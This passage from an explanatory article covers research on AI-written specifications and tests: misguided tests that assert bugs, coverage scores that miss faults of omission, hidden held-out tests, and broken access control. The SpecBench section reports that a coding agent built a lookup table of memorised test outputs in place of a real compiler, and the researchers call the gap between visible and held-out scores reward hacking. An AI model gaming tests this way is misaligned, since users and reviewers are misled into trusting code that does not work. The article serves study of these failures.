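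Evidence about specifications in everyday projects is limited. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) found fewer bugs per thousand lines in projects with better specifications, but the correlation was weak (−0.18), and careful teams may both write better specifications and produce fewer bugs. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom made tools for spec-driven development. They reported that agents behaved more reliably but that planning and review took more effort. The researchers also warn that specifications that include implementation details tend to go out of date.

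### When an AI drafts the specification

An obvious way to reduce the effort is to let a model write the scenarios. *From Law to Gherkin* (Hassani, Sabetzadeh and Amyot, 2025) tested this on Canadian food-safety regulations. Claude and Llama turned 30 legal provisions into scenarios, and ten students trained in software requirements rated the results. In 94 percent of the ratings, the students judged the scenarios mostly or fully complete, and in 92 percent they reported significant time savings.

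The students' comments, however, described problems with some scenarios. One provision applies when a label on imported food names the Canadian company responsible. The words "Imported by" or "Imported for" must come before the name, in English and French, unless the label shows where the food came from. The scenarios required the name but not these words, so software built from them could pass every test and still print illegal labels. Another provision requires inspectors to calculate the volume a liquid would have at 20 °C. For this provision, the model invented a system that displayed a warning and did not record measurements taken at any other temperature.

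Hassani and colleagues consider omissions the greater danger, because a reader can see an invented warning but has to know the law to notice a missing clause. This may partly explain why people who aren't food-safety specialists gave high ratings for completeness. In business scenarios, the gaps may often involve rules that call for a refusal, such as the second approval. *Epic-Organized vs. Requirement-Aligned Gherkin* (2026) notes that GPT models tend to write too few scenarios in which something should fail or be refused, so its prompt required at least one for every feature.

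Even a mathematically precise specification needs a knowledgeable reader. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a human review of formal specifications for 300 programming problems. Nine of the 14 specification errors found were caught only by this review, after a computer-checked proof had already succeeded. The proof had shown that two formal versions of a requirement agreed, but both were wrong. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that people should review specifications instead of generated code, since the code can always be produced again. But an error in the specification would then affect every new version of the program. One practitioner in the EPIC study also doubted that anybody would want to read everything that agents write.

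The source of the draft also matters. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote formal specifications for faulty programs, and only about a quarter of the programs received a valid specification that matched the original requirement. When a specification wrongly approved a faulty program, it was more often because the model had copied the program's mistake than because the specification was too weak to detect it. A team can avoid copying mistakes from the code by having the specification drafted before the code is written, but a draft based on the shop's eight-word ticket would still lack the approval rule.

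## How generated tests repeat the code's mistake

A model that drafts a specification or tests from faulty code can copy the fault into them. For example, if the shop's code refunds the list price of a discounted item, an agent that tests it on a €100 item sold for €80 may write €100 as the expected refund. A misguided test asserts the fault, so it passes on the faulty code and fails on the corrected code.

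### From faulty code to a passing test

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a real bug, known as Lang-14, in Commons Lang, a library of basic functions for Java. The library's `equals` function should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java can store text in several kinds of object, including a String, which never changes, and a StringBuilder, which a program can edit. The text "abc" should count as equal to "abc" whichever kind of object holds each one. But the function used String's own comparison, which returns "false" whenever the other object is not also a String.

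When a model read this version and wrote tests for it, it correctly predicted that the code returns "false" when comparing "abc" in a String with "abc" in a StringBuilder. It treated this behaviour as intended and wrote a test that expects "false", so the test passes. A developer skimming the suite might be impressed that it covers such an unusual case.

The test's input is well chosen because the code handles it incorrectly. Only the expected result is wrong, and if it were "true", the test would have exposed the bug.

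### How often tests assert the fault

To measure how common this is, Zhao and colleagues used Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects that includes the faulty and fixed versions of each program. They selected 318 methods (functions that belong to a class) covering 233 bugs. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, wrote tests for each method, once from the faulty version and once from the fixed one. Two models ran with and without step-by-step reasoning, so the averages cover 13 configurations.

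The researchers then ran each test on both versions, which gives four possible outcomes:

| Faulty version | Fixed version | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The test does not touch the bug |
| Fail | Pass | The test exposes the bug |
| Pass | Fail | The test is misguided |
| Fail | Fail | The test expects something that neither version does |

Tests written from faulty code confirmed the bug more often (3.84 percent) than they exposed it (2.98 percent). Of the tests written from fixed code, 0.46 percent confirmed the bug and 8.51 percent exposed it. The percentages are small because a bug usually affects only a few inputs, and most tests use other inputs, so they don't distinguish the faulty code from the fixed code.

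A team can't generate tests from fixed code before it has found the bug, so the results for fixed code are only a reference point. Zhao and colleagues point out that these results suggest earlier studies overestimated how many bugs generated tests find, because those studies gave the models correct code.

The models that wrote the most bug-exposing tests from fixed code also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest share of both, at 10.77 and 5.27 percent. Across the 13 configurations, the correlation between the two kinds of test was 0.90 by number and 0.72 by share. The correlation by share is the fairer measure, because a model that writes more tests overall will tend to write more of both kinds. A likely explanation is that a model that is good at working out what code does will also write tests that match the code's behavior when that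 behavior is wrong. If so, a team can't expect a more capable model to solve the problem by itself.

The researchers also checked whether faulty code makes a misguided test look more probable to a model. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given everything before it. For a test T of |T| tokens and a piece of code C, they calculated the average:

score = (1/|T|) × Σ log P(tᵢ | C, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

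With DeepSeek-V3 as the scoring model, misguided tests averaged −1.21 after the faulty code and −1.31 after the fixed code. The 0.10 difference means each token was, on average, about 10 percent more probable after the faulty code. Tests that exposed the bug showed the opposite pattern, averaging −1.30 after the faulty code and −1.23 after the fixed code. Two other models gave similar results. Each model scored only tests written by models from other developers, so a preference for its own style can't explain these results.

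### Why an earlier metric overstated the effect

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, had already tried to measure how much faulty code misleads models. One of their metrics was the share of generated tests that pass on the faulty code. This overstates the effect, because faulty code behaves correctly on most inputs, so correct tests can pass too. For example, a test that expects `equals` to return `true` for two Strings containing "abc" is correct, and it passes on both the faulty and the fixed version.

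Zhao and colleagues identified the misguided tests by running every test on both the faulty and the fixed code. On average, 2,181 tests per configuration passed on the faulty code. Only 138 of these, or about 6 percent, were misguided, meaning they failed on the fixed code.

Other results in the earlier study don't depend on this metric. On HumanEval, the set of short Python problems, 80.4 percent of tests were correct when the model was given the task description and correct code, compared with 57.1 percent when the code was incorrect. On 41 tasks from real projects, tests written from correct code detected 13.5 percent of the bugs, and tests written from incorrect code detected 7.1 percent. Huang and colleagues conclude that generated tests are better suited to protecting mature code than to checking new code, where they are more likely to "bake in" errors. The same risk applies when a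 coding agent tests code it has just written.

### Writing the code and the tests in one session

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, reproduced that situation. Five models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote ten solutions to each problem in three sets of Python tasks. The researchers kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers and, for each problem, chose the one whose fault was hardest to detect, leaving out any that failed more than half of the reference tests. Each model then wrote tests for its own faulty code.

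When the model wrote tests in the same conversation as the code, the tests detected about 14 percent of the faults. When it wrote them in a new conversation that contained only the task description, they detected 25 percent. A test counted as detecting a fault only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on the reference solution. Both figures are for faults that the researchers had selected as difficult.

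Starting a new conversation did not help if it included the code. When the models were given both the description and the code in a new conversation, their fault detection rate was on average 13.2 percentage points lower than with the description alone. With only the code, it was 15.1 points lower. The difference between the two was not statistically significant for any model, which suggests that a model relies mainly on the code when it is given both. Khullar and colleagues found that a new conversation made GPT-5 a better judge of its own patches, but for writing tests, leaving out the code seems to matter more than starting a new conversation.

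Prompting the models to reason more didn't recover the loss either. The researchers tried having them reason step by step before writing the tests, and having them question and correct their tests afterwards. Both methods produced more tests than using the description alone, but detected 13.4 points fewer faults.

Another comparison suggests that the problem lies in the tests' oracles, which define the expected results. A test triggers a fault when it uses an input on which the faulty code and the reference solution differ, but it can still miss the fault if its expected result is wrong. The tests written from the description detected the most faults, even though they often triggered the fewest. In those cases, the tests written with the code in view triggered at least as many faults but missed more of them because their expected results were wrong.

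None of the models in the experiment wrote tests for another model's code, so it doesn't show whether models are especially misled by their own. Huang and colleagues found that models were less misled by their own code than by other models' code. Having a different model write the tests may therefore achieve little if it also starts from the code.

### What happens when the tests stay in the project

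Most teams keep their tests and rerun them after every change to check that it hasn't broken something that used to work. This is called regression testing. A misguided test does the opposite, because it fails when someone fixes the code.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied such tests in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, using 145 merged pull requests from three large Python projects: SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. They made 60,780 small changes to the code around these pull requests, such as reversing a condition. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but that a model could detect when it saw both the correct and faulty versions. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the faulty pull requests without seeing the correct code. It had up to six attempts to produce a test that passed and ran the changed lines.

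| Percentage of | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tests that exposed the fault | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Generated tests that were misguided | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Misguided tests that still asserted the fault at the end | 85.5 | 82.8 | 90.9 |
| Faults behind misguided tests that the project's own tests later caught | 36.3 | 6.1 | 7.6 |

In one SciPy example, the fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error, and the generated test expected that error. Depending on the project, between 37 and 57 percent of the misguided tests expected an error of some kind.

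Tools for generating regression tests contribute to the problem because they usually keep a test only if it passes on the current code, and revise or discard it if it fails. If the code is faulty, this rule removes every test that exposes the fault. The first row of the table is above zero only because the researchers also kept tests that still failed after the last attempt. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder effect when they returned error messages to the models and asked for revisions. After three rounds, the tests written from faulty code included on average about 32 more that were misguided but only 18 more that exposed the bug. The problem predates language models, since conventional test generators record whatever the code currently does.

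Charoosaei and colleagues checked whether the misguided tests would begin to detect their faults as the projects changed. They put each fault back into every later version of its project, over as many as 49 further pull requests, and reran its test. Only seven of the 2,480 pairs of fault and test ended with the test detecting the fault. All seven were in pandas, where later changes made the faulty code crash. Most of the other pairs that dropped out did so because developers had rewritten the faulty code.

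They also simulated projects that gained a new fault and its misguided test at many of the later pull requests, with up to 24 faults present at once. By the end, 83 to 92 percent of the faults still had a working test that asserted the faulty behavior. Other faults almost never changed a test's result.

These figures don't show how long the bugs would have lasted in practice. The researchers restored each fault even when one of the project's own tests would have exposed it, which was the case for more than a third of the faults in SciPy. The faults were also artificial, the study used only one small model, and the simulated developer accepted every generated test without reading it. The persistence is less surprising than the percentages make it seem, because a test that asserts faulty behavior should keep passing while the relevant code stays the same.

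A test that repeats a bug causes trouble when someone fixes the bug. If a developer corrects the shop's refund code to pay back €80, the old test fails because it checks for €100. The developer has to find out whether the correction broke something or the test was always wrong, perhaps months after anyone last thought about it. The study did not observe developers in this position. A coding agent told to make all the tests pass could also restore the bug. Charoosaei and colleagues advise developers to check the expected values in a generated test against the specification or the pull request description before merging it. They also suggest that tools should report a failing test as a possible bug in the code instead of automatically repairing the test.

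### Replacing the code with a description

One way to keep the code from misleading the model is to withhold it when asking for tests. Zhao and colleagues first asked each model to describe what a method was meant to do, warning it that the code might contain bugs. They then gave it the description in place of the method's code and asked for tests. For Lang-14, the description included enough detail about comparing contents for the model to write a test with "true" as the expected result, which exposed the bug.

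The table shows the average number of methods, out of 318, for which a model wrote at least one test of each kind. A method can count in both columns.

| Material for writing the tests | Bug exposed | Misguided test |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 45 | 62 |
| Code and description | 52 | 61 |
| Neither | 55 | 29 |
| Description | 73 | 48 |
| Code, with instructions to look for bugs first | 54 | 66 |
| Description, written after looking for bugs | 87 | 42 |

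The tests exposed the bug in about 45 methods when they were generated from the code, and in 73 when a description replaced the code. Providing both raised the number only to 52. Providing neither raised it to 55, but many of those tests were guesses, and only 57 percent passed on either version of the code, compared with 81 percent with the description.

The best results came from asking the model to look for mistakes and missing safeguards before it wrote the description. One method in the study inserts a tooltip into a web page and should first neutralise any characters that a browser would interpret as code. The faulty version skipped this step. The basic description said the text should already be safe when the method receives it, and led to three misguided tests and none that exposed the bug. The description written after the search for mistakes said the method makes the text safe,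 and led to five tests that exposed the bug. A small drawback of the search was that the share of tests that failed on both the faulty and correct versions rose from about 16 to 18 percent.

The tests still missed most of the bugs, exposing none in about 245 of the 318 methods with the basic description and about 231 with the improved one. (These are counts of methods, and one bug can affect several.) This is partly because a description written from faulty code can contain the fault. Two people read all 636 improved descriptions and found that 15 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 21 percent of Qwen3-Coder-Plus's repeated the bug, while 62 and 47 percent stated the correct behaviour. Even when Gemini's description was correct, its tests exposed the bug in only 80 of 198 methods, since the model may still not test the input on which the code fails.

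Konstantinou and colleagues also tested summaries and found no benefit. When the models summarised the code before writing tests, fault detection was 15.5 points lower than with the original task description, about the same loss as with the code alone. The two studies may not disagree, because the summary seems to have been added to the code, and Zhao and colleagues also found that adding a description helps little. A summary of what code does is also different from a description of what it should do. The original request, if available, is a better source than a reconstruction.

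A model can infer a method's purpose only from clues such as its name and the surrounding code. `equals` is an easy case because any Java programmer would know roughly what it should do. The code in Defects4J is also public, so the models may have learned how the fixed versions behave. Zhao and colleagues doubt that the models were recalling memorised tests, since the results improved when a paraphrase replaced the code. But they accept that a model may not know enough to infer what specialised or private software should do. The shop's rule about second approvals is an example of something a model might not be able to infer.

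### Tests written from requirements

A requirement written by someone who knows the intended behaviour avoids this reconstruction. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma and Eistv (2026) tested whether models can turn such requirements into oracles. Their pilot study used ten Commons Lang bugs. For each bug, they compared the faulty and fixed code and described the correct behaviour in non-technical language. Five models then wrote Java code to calculate the expected results from the requirement, without seeing the program or any examples.

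The researchers compared these results with those of an oracle they had written from the same requirement. DeepSeek-V3 matched it on 89 percent of test cases on average, Llama-3 on 87 percent and the much smaller Mistral-7B on 66 percent. Four of the five models matched the researchers' oracle more closely than they matched the actual program. A team would want this from an independent check, because an oracle that reproduced the program's behavior could not reveal the program's faults.

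Results varied much more between bugs than the averages show. Every model was right about a rule for time zones, but all of them did badly on a rule for choosing a number's type based on how many digits it had. Clear wording did not guarantee success. The models handled a requirement about whitespace inconsistently, although ChatGPT rated it the least technical and least ambiguous of the ten.

The study covers only ten bugs from one library, so it shows that the approach is feasible but not how well it would work elsewhere. The requirements also came from people who had already seen the fixes, so each one addressed the behaviour that the program had got wrong. Zietsman's scenarios had the same advantage. Ma and Eistv call them business requirements, but the requirements in their study describe general-purpose functions for text and numbers rather than an organisation's private rules, and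 models are likely to have seen such functions in training.

### Which errors generated tests look for

A test with the correct expected output catches a bug only if its input makes the code fail. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that models choose inputs that catch the kinds of mistakes models make but miss many that people make. They studied contest problems, which have many incorrect human solutions. In their analysis, errors in model-written programs clustered while human errors varied widely, and tests built mainly with models missed far more human errors than model errors.

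Generated tests can still miss errors in AI-written code, even if they target the kinds of mistakes models make. The researchers also found that models' solutions easily passed tests written by the models themselves but did substantially worse on the official tests for the same problems. They then submitted model-written solutions that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a widely used benchmark, to the contest site LeetCode, which found errors in 20 percent of those for medium problems and 40 percent of those for hard ones. LiveCodeBench takes its expected results from correct solutions, so its tests probably missed these errors because of the choice of inputs, not because the expected results were wrong.

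The evidence that models overlook their own errors in particular is weaker, because easy tests would also produce high pass rates, whoever wrote the program. To separate the two explanations, a study would have to run each model's tests on its own faulty programs and on equally difficult faulty programs by other models.

Writing more tests of the same kind brings diminishing returns. Ma and colleagues estimate the chance that a set of n tests detects an error as:

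detection rate ≈ 1 − (1 − p)^m, where m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here p is the average chance that one test detects the error, and ρ is the average correlation between tests, which is positive if they tend to detect or miss the error together. The number m is how many independent tests the set is equivalent to. Suppose each test has a 20 percent chance of detecting an error. Fifty independent tests would almost certainly find it. With a correlation of 0.1, fifty tests are equivalent to only about 8.5 independent ones and find it 85 percent of the time. At that correlation, no number of tests is equivalent to more than ten independent ones, so the detection rate levels off at 89 percent. This is an approximation, but the researchers saw the same levelling off when they added random inputs.

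More varied inputs caught more wrong solutions. The researchers built a system that shows a model correct and incorrect human solutions and asks it to design tests around the differences. On 270 recent problems, fifty tests per problem detected 90.6 percent of the wrong human solutions, compared with 81.1 percent for random inputs. But the tests caught every known wrong solution for only 32.6 percent of the problems, up from 16.7 percent. The improvement may be partly specific to this setting, because the system learned from wrong solutions to the same problems it was tested on. A company writing a new refund function would not have a collection of wrong solutions to learn from.

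## How a test suite can be complete and still miss a business rule

Developers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. A suite can reach 100 percent on all three while the program breaks a business rule. Tools calculate these scores from the code that exists, so a check missing from the program doesn't lower them.

### What the scores measure

Line coverage is the percentage of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is stricter and counts the outcomes of each decision. For an `if`, the tests have to include one case where the condition is true and one where it is false. *Covered Is Not Checked* (2026) reports that the aviation standard DO-178C requires a still stricter measure for the most critical aircraft software. The paper also notes that coverage shows only that code ran. A suite that calls every function but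 never compares a result with an expected one can still reach 100 percent.

Mutation testing also depends on the expected results. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing "greater than" with "at least", and runs the tests on the changed copy, or mutant. If any test fails, the mutant is caught; otherwise it survives.

mutation score = mutants caught / (mutants caught + mutants that survive)

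The calculation leaves out mutants that behave exactly like the original, since no test could catch them.

### A refund function with perfect scores

Suppose the shop has a rule that all refunds on an order together may not exceed the order's total. A coding agent writes this function:

```python
def refund(order, amount):
    if amount > order.total:
        raise RefundRefused()
    order.refunded += amount
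    pay(order.customer, amount)
```

The `raise` line refuses the refund and ends the function. The line after it adds the amount to a running sum. The agent also writes four tests, each of which starts with a new order of €100:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Refund €40 | The shop pays €40 |
| Refund €100 | The shop pays €100 |
| Refund €120 | The shop refuses and pays nothing |
| Refund €40, then €20 | The running sum is €60 |

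The €120 test runs the refusal and the other tests run the remaining lines, so line coverage is 100 percent. Branch coverage is also 100 percent, because the condition is true for €120 and false for the other amounts. The tests catch the usual mutants too:

| Change to the function | Test that fails |
|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | €100, because the function refuses it |
| `>` becomes `<` | €40, because the function refuses it |
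| The check disappears | €120, because the shop pays it |
| `+=` becomes `=` | €40 then €20, because the running sum is €20 |
| The payment disappears | €40, because the customer gets nothing |

Now a customer gets €60 refunded on Monday and another €60 on Tuesday. Each refund is below €100, so the function allows both, and the shop pays out €120 on a €100 order.

A test for this fault would request two refunds of €60 and expect the shop to refuse the second, leaving the running sum at €60. It fails on the agent's function. To correct the function, a developer has to include the earlier refunds in the check:

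```python
    if order.refunded + amount > order.total:
```

The original four tests also pass on the corrected function, so they can't tell the two versions apart. Mutation testing can't reveal this weakness by deleting `order.refunded +` from the agent's version, because the agent never wrote it. If the agent had written the correct check, a tool could have deleted that term and reproduced the faulty function. That mutant would have survived all four tests, and the developer would have known that a test was missing.

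### Missing code as a kind of fault

Testers call a missing check a fault of omission, and they have long known that coverage can't reveal one. In an example from Google (2008), a function can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error. The calling code handles the fatal error and treats everything else as success. Tests for success and for the fatal error produce 100 percent coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the bug, but it adds no coverage, so it looks redundant.

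This can cause tools that select generated tests automatically to make wrong choices. Meta's TestGen-LLM discards generated tests that add no coverage, even if they pass, according to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026). TestGen-LLM would reject the test with two €60 refunds for that reason alone. Another tool, MuTAP, gives surviving mutants back to the model so it can write stronger tests. None of the usual mutants survive the refund tests, so MuTAP would have none of them to give back.

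Faults of omission also seem to be common. *Code Sophistication* (2022) cites a study by Hemmati in which they were the largest category of faults that coverage criteria left undetected. They are hard to find partly because the surrounding code may give no clue that something is missing. The refund function does contain one clue, a running sum that its check never uses, and a careful reader may wonder why. But nothing in the function suggests that a refund above €500 needs a second approval. A missing permission check can be just as invisible, and exposing one takes a test with two users.

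In *Faults of Omission*, Marick (2000) distinguished between omissions in the coding, the design and the requirements. If the shop's ticket states the limit on total refunds and the agent leaves it out, the omission is in the coding. If nobody wrote the rule down, the omission is in the requirements, and a test based on the ticket would miss it too.

*Assisted Coverage Closure* (2015) explains that safety standards for cars and aircraft require developers to derive their tests from the requirements. If the tests include every case in the requirements, a missing feature makes at least one test fail. Developers can then use coverage to check the tests, because code that no test runs may point to a case they left out. An agent that writes tests from its own code and reports their coverage has not derived them from the requirements, which could have revealed a missing feature.

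### From one test to a general property

The test with two refunds of €60 tries one way of breaking the rule. Three refunds of €40 would break it too, as would €100 followed by €1. All of these tests come from the same property, which is that the payments on an order never add up to more than its total:

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ order total

Here p₁ to pₙ are the amounts that the shop has paid after any sequence of refund requests.

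A property-based test checks a statement like this on many generated inputs, while an ordinary test checks one chosen example. For the refund function, a tool would create orders, make random sequences of requests and add up the payments after each request. It would probably quickly find a sequence that breaks the rule. However, the test has to make several requests on the same order, because a single request would never expose the fault, whatever the amount.

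A property covers only what it states. A function that refused every refund would satisfy this property, so the shop still needs the test for an ordinary €40 refund. The agent's function also accepts a refund of minus €40, and the property doesn't rule that out because a negative refund lowers the sum.

A model that wrote the property from the faulty function might check only that no single refund exceeds the order total. The faulty function meets this condition, so the test would pass on every input the tool generated.

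### How well the scores predict bug detection

Coverage and mutation scores could still be useful if suites with higher scores generally caught more bugs. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) tested this in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, using the 318 Java methods and 13 model configurations from their study of misguided tests. They analysed more than 100,000 generated tests.

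In one part of the study, the models wrote tests from the corrected code, and the researchers checked whether those tests failed on the faulty version. This resembles regression testing of code that is currently correct. Models whose tests had higher branch coverage tended to detect more of the bugs, with a correlation of 0.86 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlation with bug detection was also 0.86 for the mutation score, and 0.62 for statement coverage, which is almost the same as line coverage.

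These figures compare one model with another and rest on only 13 data points. When the researchers compared different test suites by the same model, the correlations were weak, typically below 0.2 for coverage. A team might therefore use the scores to choose a model for writing tests, but they are a poor guide to which of that model's suites will catch more bugs.

But when the models wrote tests from the faulty code, coverage correlated only weakly with bug detection, even in comparisons between models. The researchers could not use the mutation score, because mutation testing starts with tests that pass on the current code. A developer would first have to remove every test that exposes the bug, such as the test with two €60 refunds in the refund example.

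Earlier researchers, who mostly studied human-written tests, were more sceptical about the scores in general. Inozemtseva and Holmes found that coverage was a poor guide to a suite's strength once they compared suites of equal size. In the newer study, the number of tests made little difference. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen think this is because each model wrote as many tests as a method seemed to need. The earlier researchers drew tests at random from a whole project, so their larger suites covered more because they were larger.

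Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied what happens when models write both the code and the tests. Five models wrote 233,300 Python programs, half of them from task descriptions with deliberate defects such as missing details, and 73,785 of the programs were faulty. The researchers discarded faults that a quarter or more of the available tests would trigger, then kept the hardest remaining one for each combination of task and model, which left 6,066 faults.

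They built each suite by picking tests at random from a generated pool and keeping those that raised a given score, until the suite scored as high as the whole pool. Suites built for statement coverage triggered 32.9 percent of the faults, those for branch coverage 38.9 percent and those for mutation score 32.2 percent, but they detected only about 1 to 2 percent. In roughly two-thirds of cases, the suite had no input on which the faulty program behaved incorrectly. In nearly all the others, it had such an input, but its expected results did not expose the fault. Choosing tests by any of the scores was little better than choosing the same number at random.

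These detection rates apply only to faults selected as difficult. The researchers excluded nearly 60 percent of the faulty programs because they were too easy to catch. The suites were also limited by the weaknesses of the pool, which itself detected only 3 to 8 percent of the faults, depending on the set of tasks.

Hamidi and colleagues then had the models rewrite the expected results from the task description, without seeing the code. This raised detection by about 6.6 percentage points on average for suites built for the mutation score, and from 1 to 28.6 percent in the best case. They reported no change for suites built for coverage. That is hard to explain, because correct expected results should help any suite that triggers a fault, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

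### Tests that the agent cannot see

An agent can also miss a requirement that the specification states, if none of the tests it is given check it. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a common data format to the core of an operating system. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that checked each feature separately, and they could use these tests to improve their programs. Held-out tests, which the agents never saw, checked the same features in combination. The specification required these combinations, and a reference program for each task passed both sets of tests.

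In most settings, the agents scored almost perfectly on the visible tests but much worse on the held-out ones. For Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between the two scores was 43 to 48 percentage points. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the best model had one. Gaps tended to be larger in longer programs, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation.

| Program | Visible tests passed (%) | Held-out tests passed (%) |
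|---|---|---|
| C compiler that memorised outputs | 97 | 0 |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53 | 43 |
| SQL database | 100 | 35 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8 | 83.3 |

A compiler translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex, working as a coding agent, instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and returned the stored output. Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines earlier in the same run, but the software managing the run kept the lookup table because it compared candidates only by their scores on the visible tests.

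Deliberate tricks like this were rare. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. In the SQL database, the code for combining two tables and the code for grouping results each passed their own tests, but a query that used both failed. The shop's refund function has a similar fault. It checks single refunds and keeps a correct running sum, but it doesn't use the two together as the rule requires.

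The researchers call the gap a measure of reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the user wanted. But the gap doesn't show that an agent meant to cheat, and combined tests may just be harder to pass. When the researchers added combined tests to the visible set in a separate experiment, the gap shrank from 35 to 9 points on the database task but grew by 25 points on the C compiler task. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so each test changes the score by 9 points.

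Claude's C Compiler is the closest parallel to a missing business rule. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under human supervision and developed it against a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. The compiler passes all of them, but that suite checks whether valid programs run correctly, and a compiler also has to reject invalid ones. On 299 held-out tests, 61 of which checked for this, it scored 83.3 percent. It accepted a program that passed three values to a function with room for two, and another that defined the same variable twice. Missing checks of this kind account for almost all of the shortfall. The score may overstate the compiler's performance, since 150 of the held-out tests came from the suite used to develop it.

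A team can use the same method by hiding some of its tests from the agent. Hidden tests protect against memorised answers and may expose features that don't work together, but they will reveal a missing business rule only if somebody has included that rule in them.

### How maintainers judge changes that pass

The tests in real projects have gaps too. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) evaluated models on bug fixes and improvements that people had already made to open-source projects. The researchers ran the projects' tests and inspected 212 changes by hand. They warn that a failed fix or missing feature can go unnoticed because the suites lack the relevant tests. In some cases the model had changed nothing, and an unchanged program should still pass the tests it passed before.

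METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 pull requests written by five models. Maintainers are the people who decide which changes enter a project. Nearly all the pull requests had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked selection of SWE-bench problems. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

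The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent of them. METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent. For instance, if the maintainers accepted 34 percent of a model's changes, the adjusted rate would be 50 percent. After this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

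Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem, and some broke other parts of the project. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more of its changes that passed without working properly.

Many of the objections concerned style and quality, so the result doesn't mean that half of the passing changes were faulty. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, which human contributors normally do. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current models may do better.

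Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI notes that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because developers write them to check one particular change, not every valid solution. If a test for the refund function required the exact message "Refund exceeds order total", it would reject a correct version with the message "Only €40 left to refund". METR checked a small sample of changes that had failed the tests and found valid changes for 1 of 27 problems. The sample was not random, so the true rate could be quite different.

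## Data shown to the wrong people

Many of the rules a test suite can miss concern who may see or change a customer's data. Before a web application returns or changes a record, it has to establish who is asking, usually through a login (authentication), and whether that person may see or change it (authorization). Broken access control is a failure of authorization that lets someone read or change data they shouldn't.

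*Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels, following OWASP, an organisation that ranks broken access control first among security risks in web applications.

| Level | What goes wrong | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Someone uses a function reserved for another role | A customer calls the function that issues refunds |
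| Object | Someone reaches another person's record | A customer opens another customer's invoice |
| Field | Someone may see a record but receives a part that should stay hidden | A customer's own order arrives with the shop's private fraud score |

The page may never display the fraud score, but anyone can read what the server sent by opening the browser's developer tools. All three levels apply to changing data as well as reading it. For example, access control fails at the field level if a customer is allowed to correct the delivery address on an order and the server also accepts a new price.

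Exposed data cannot always be made private again. In November 2025, broken access control at OpenReview, a site that runs peer review for scientific conferences, revealed who had written and reviewed more than 10,000 submissions to a machine-learning conference. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers could restore the earlier review scores but not the anonymity. The paper does not attribute the flaw to AI-written code.

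### An invoice page that checks only for a login

Duarte and colleagues illustrate the object-level failure with an invoice page:

```python
@app.get("/api/invoices/<int:invoice_id>")
@login_required
def get_invoice(invoice_id):
    return Invoice.query.filter(
        Invoice.id == invoice_id).first()
```

The first line defines a route, which connects the function to a web address ending in an invoice number. The second line blocks anyone who has not logged in. The function then finds the invoice with that number and returns it without checking that it belongs to the person asking. A customer looking at invoice 1041 can change the number in the address to 1042 and read someone else's invoice.

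The correction adds one condition to the search:

```python
        Invoice.id == invoice_id,
        Invoice.account_id == current_user.id).first()
```

Suppose that invoice 1041 belongs to Ana, and that Ben is another customer.

| Who asks for invoice 1041 | Correct result | Faulty page | Corrected page |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor who has not logged in | No invoice | No invoice | No invoice |
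| Ana | Invoice | Invoice | Invoice |
| Ben | No invoice | Invoice | No invoice |

Tests for the visitor and for Ana run every line of the faulty page, but they pass on both the faulty and the corrected versions, so only the test with Ben reveals the fault. An agent that writes its tests from the faulty code might include Ben but expect him to receive the invoice, which would make the test misguided.

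### Why scanners find injection but miss this fault

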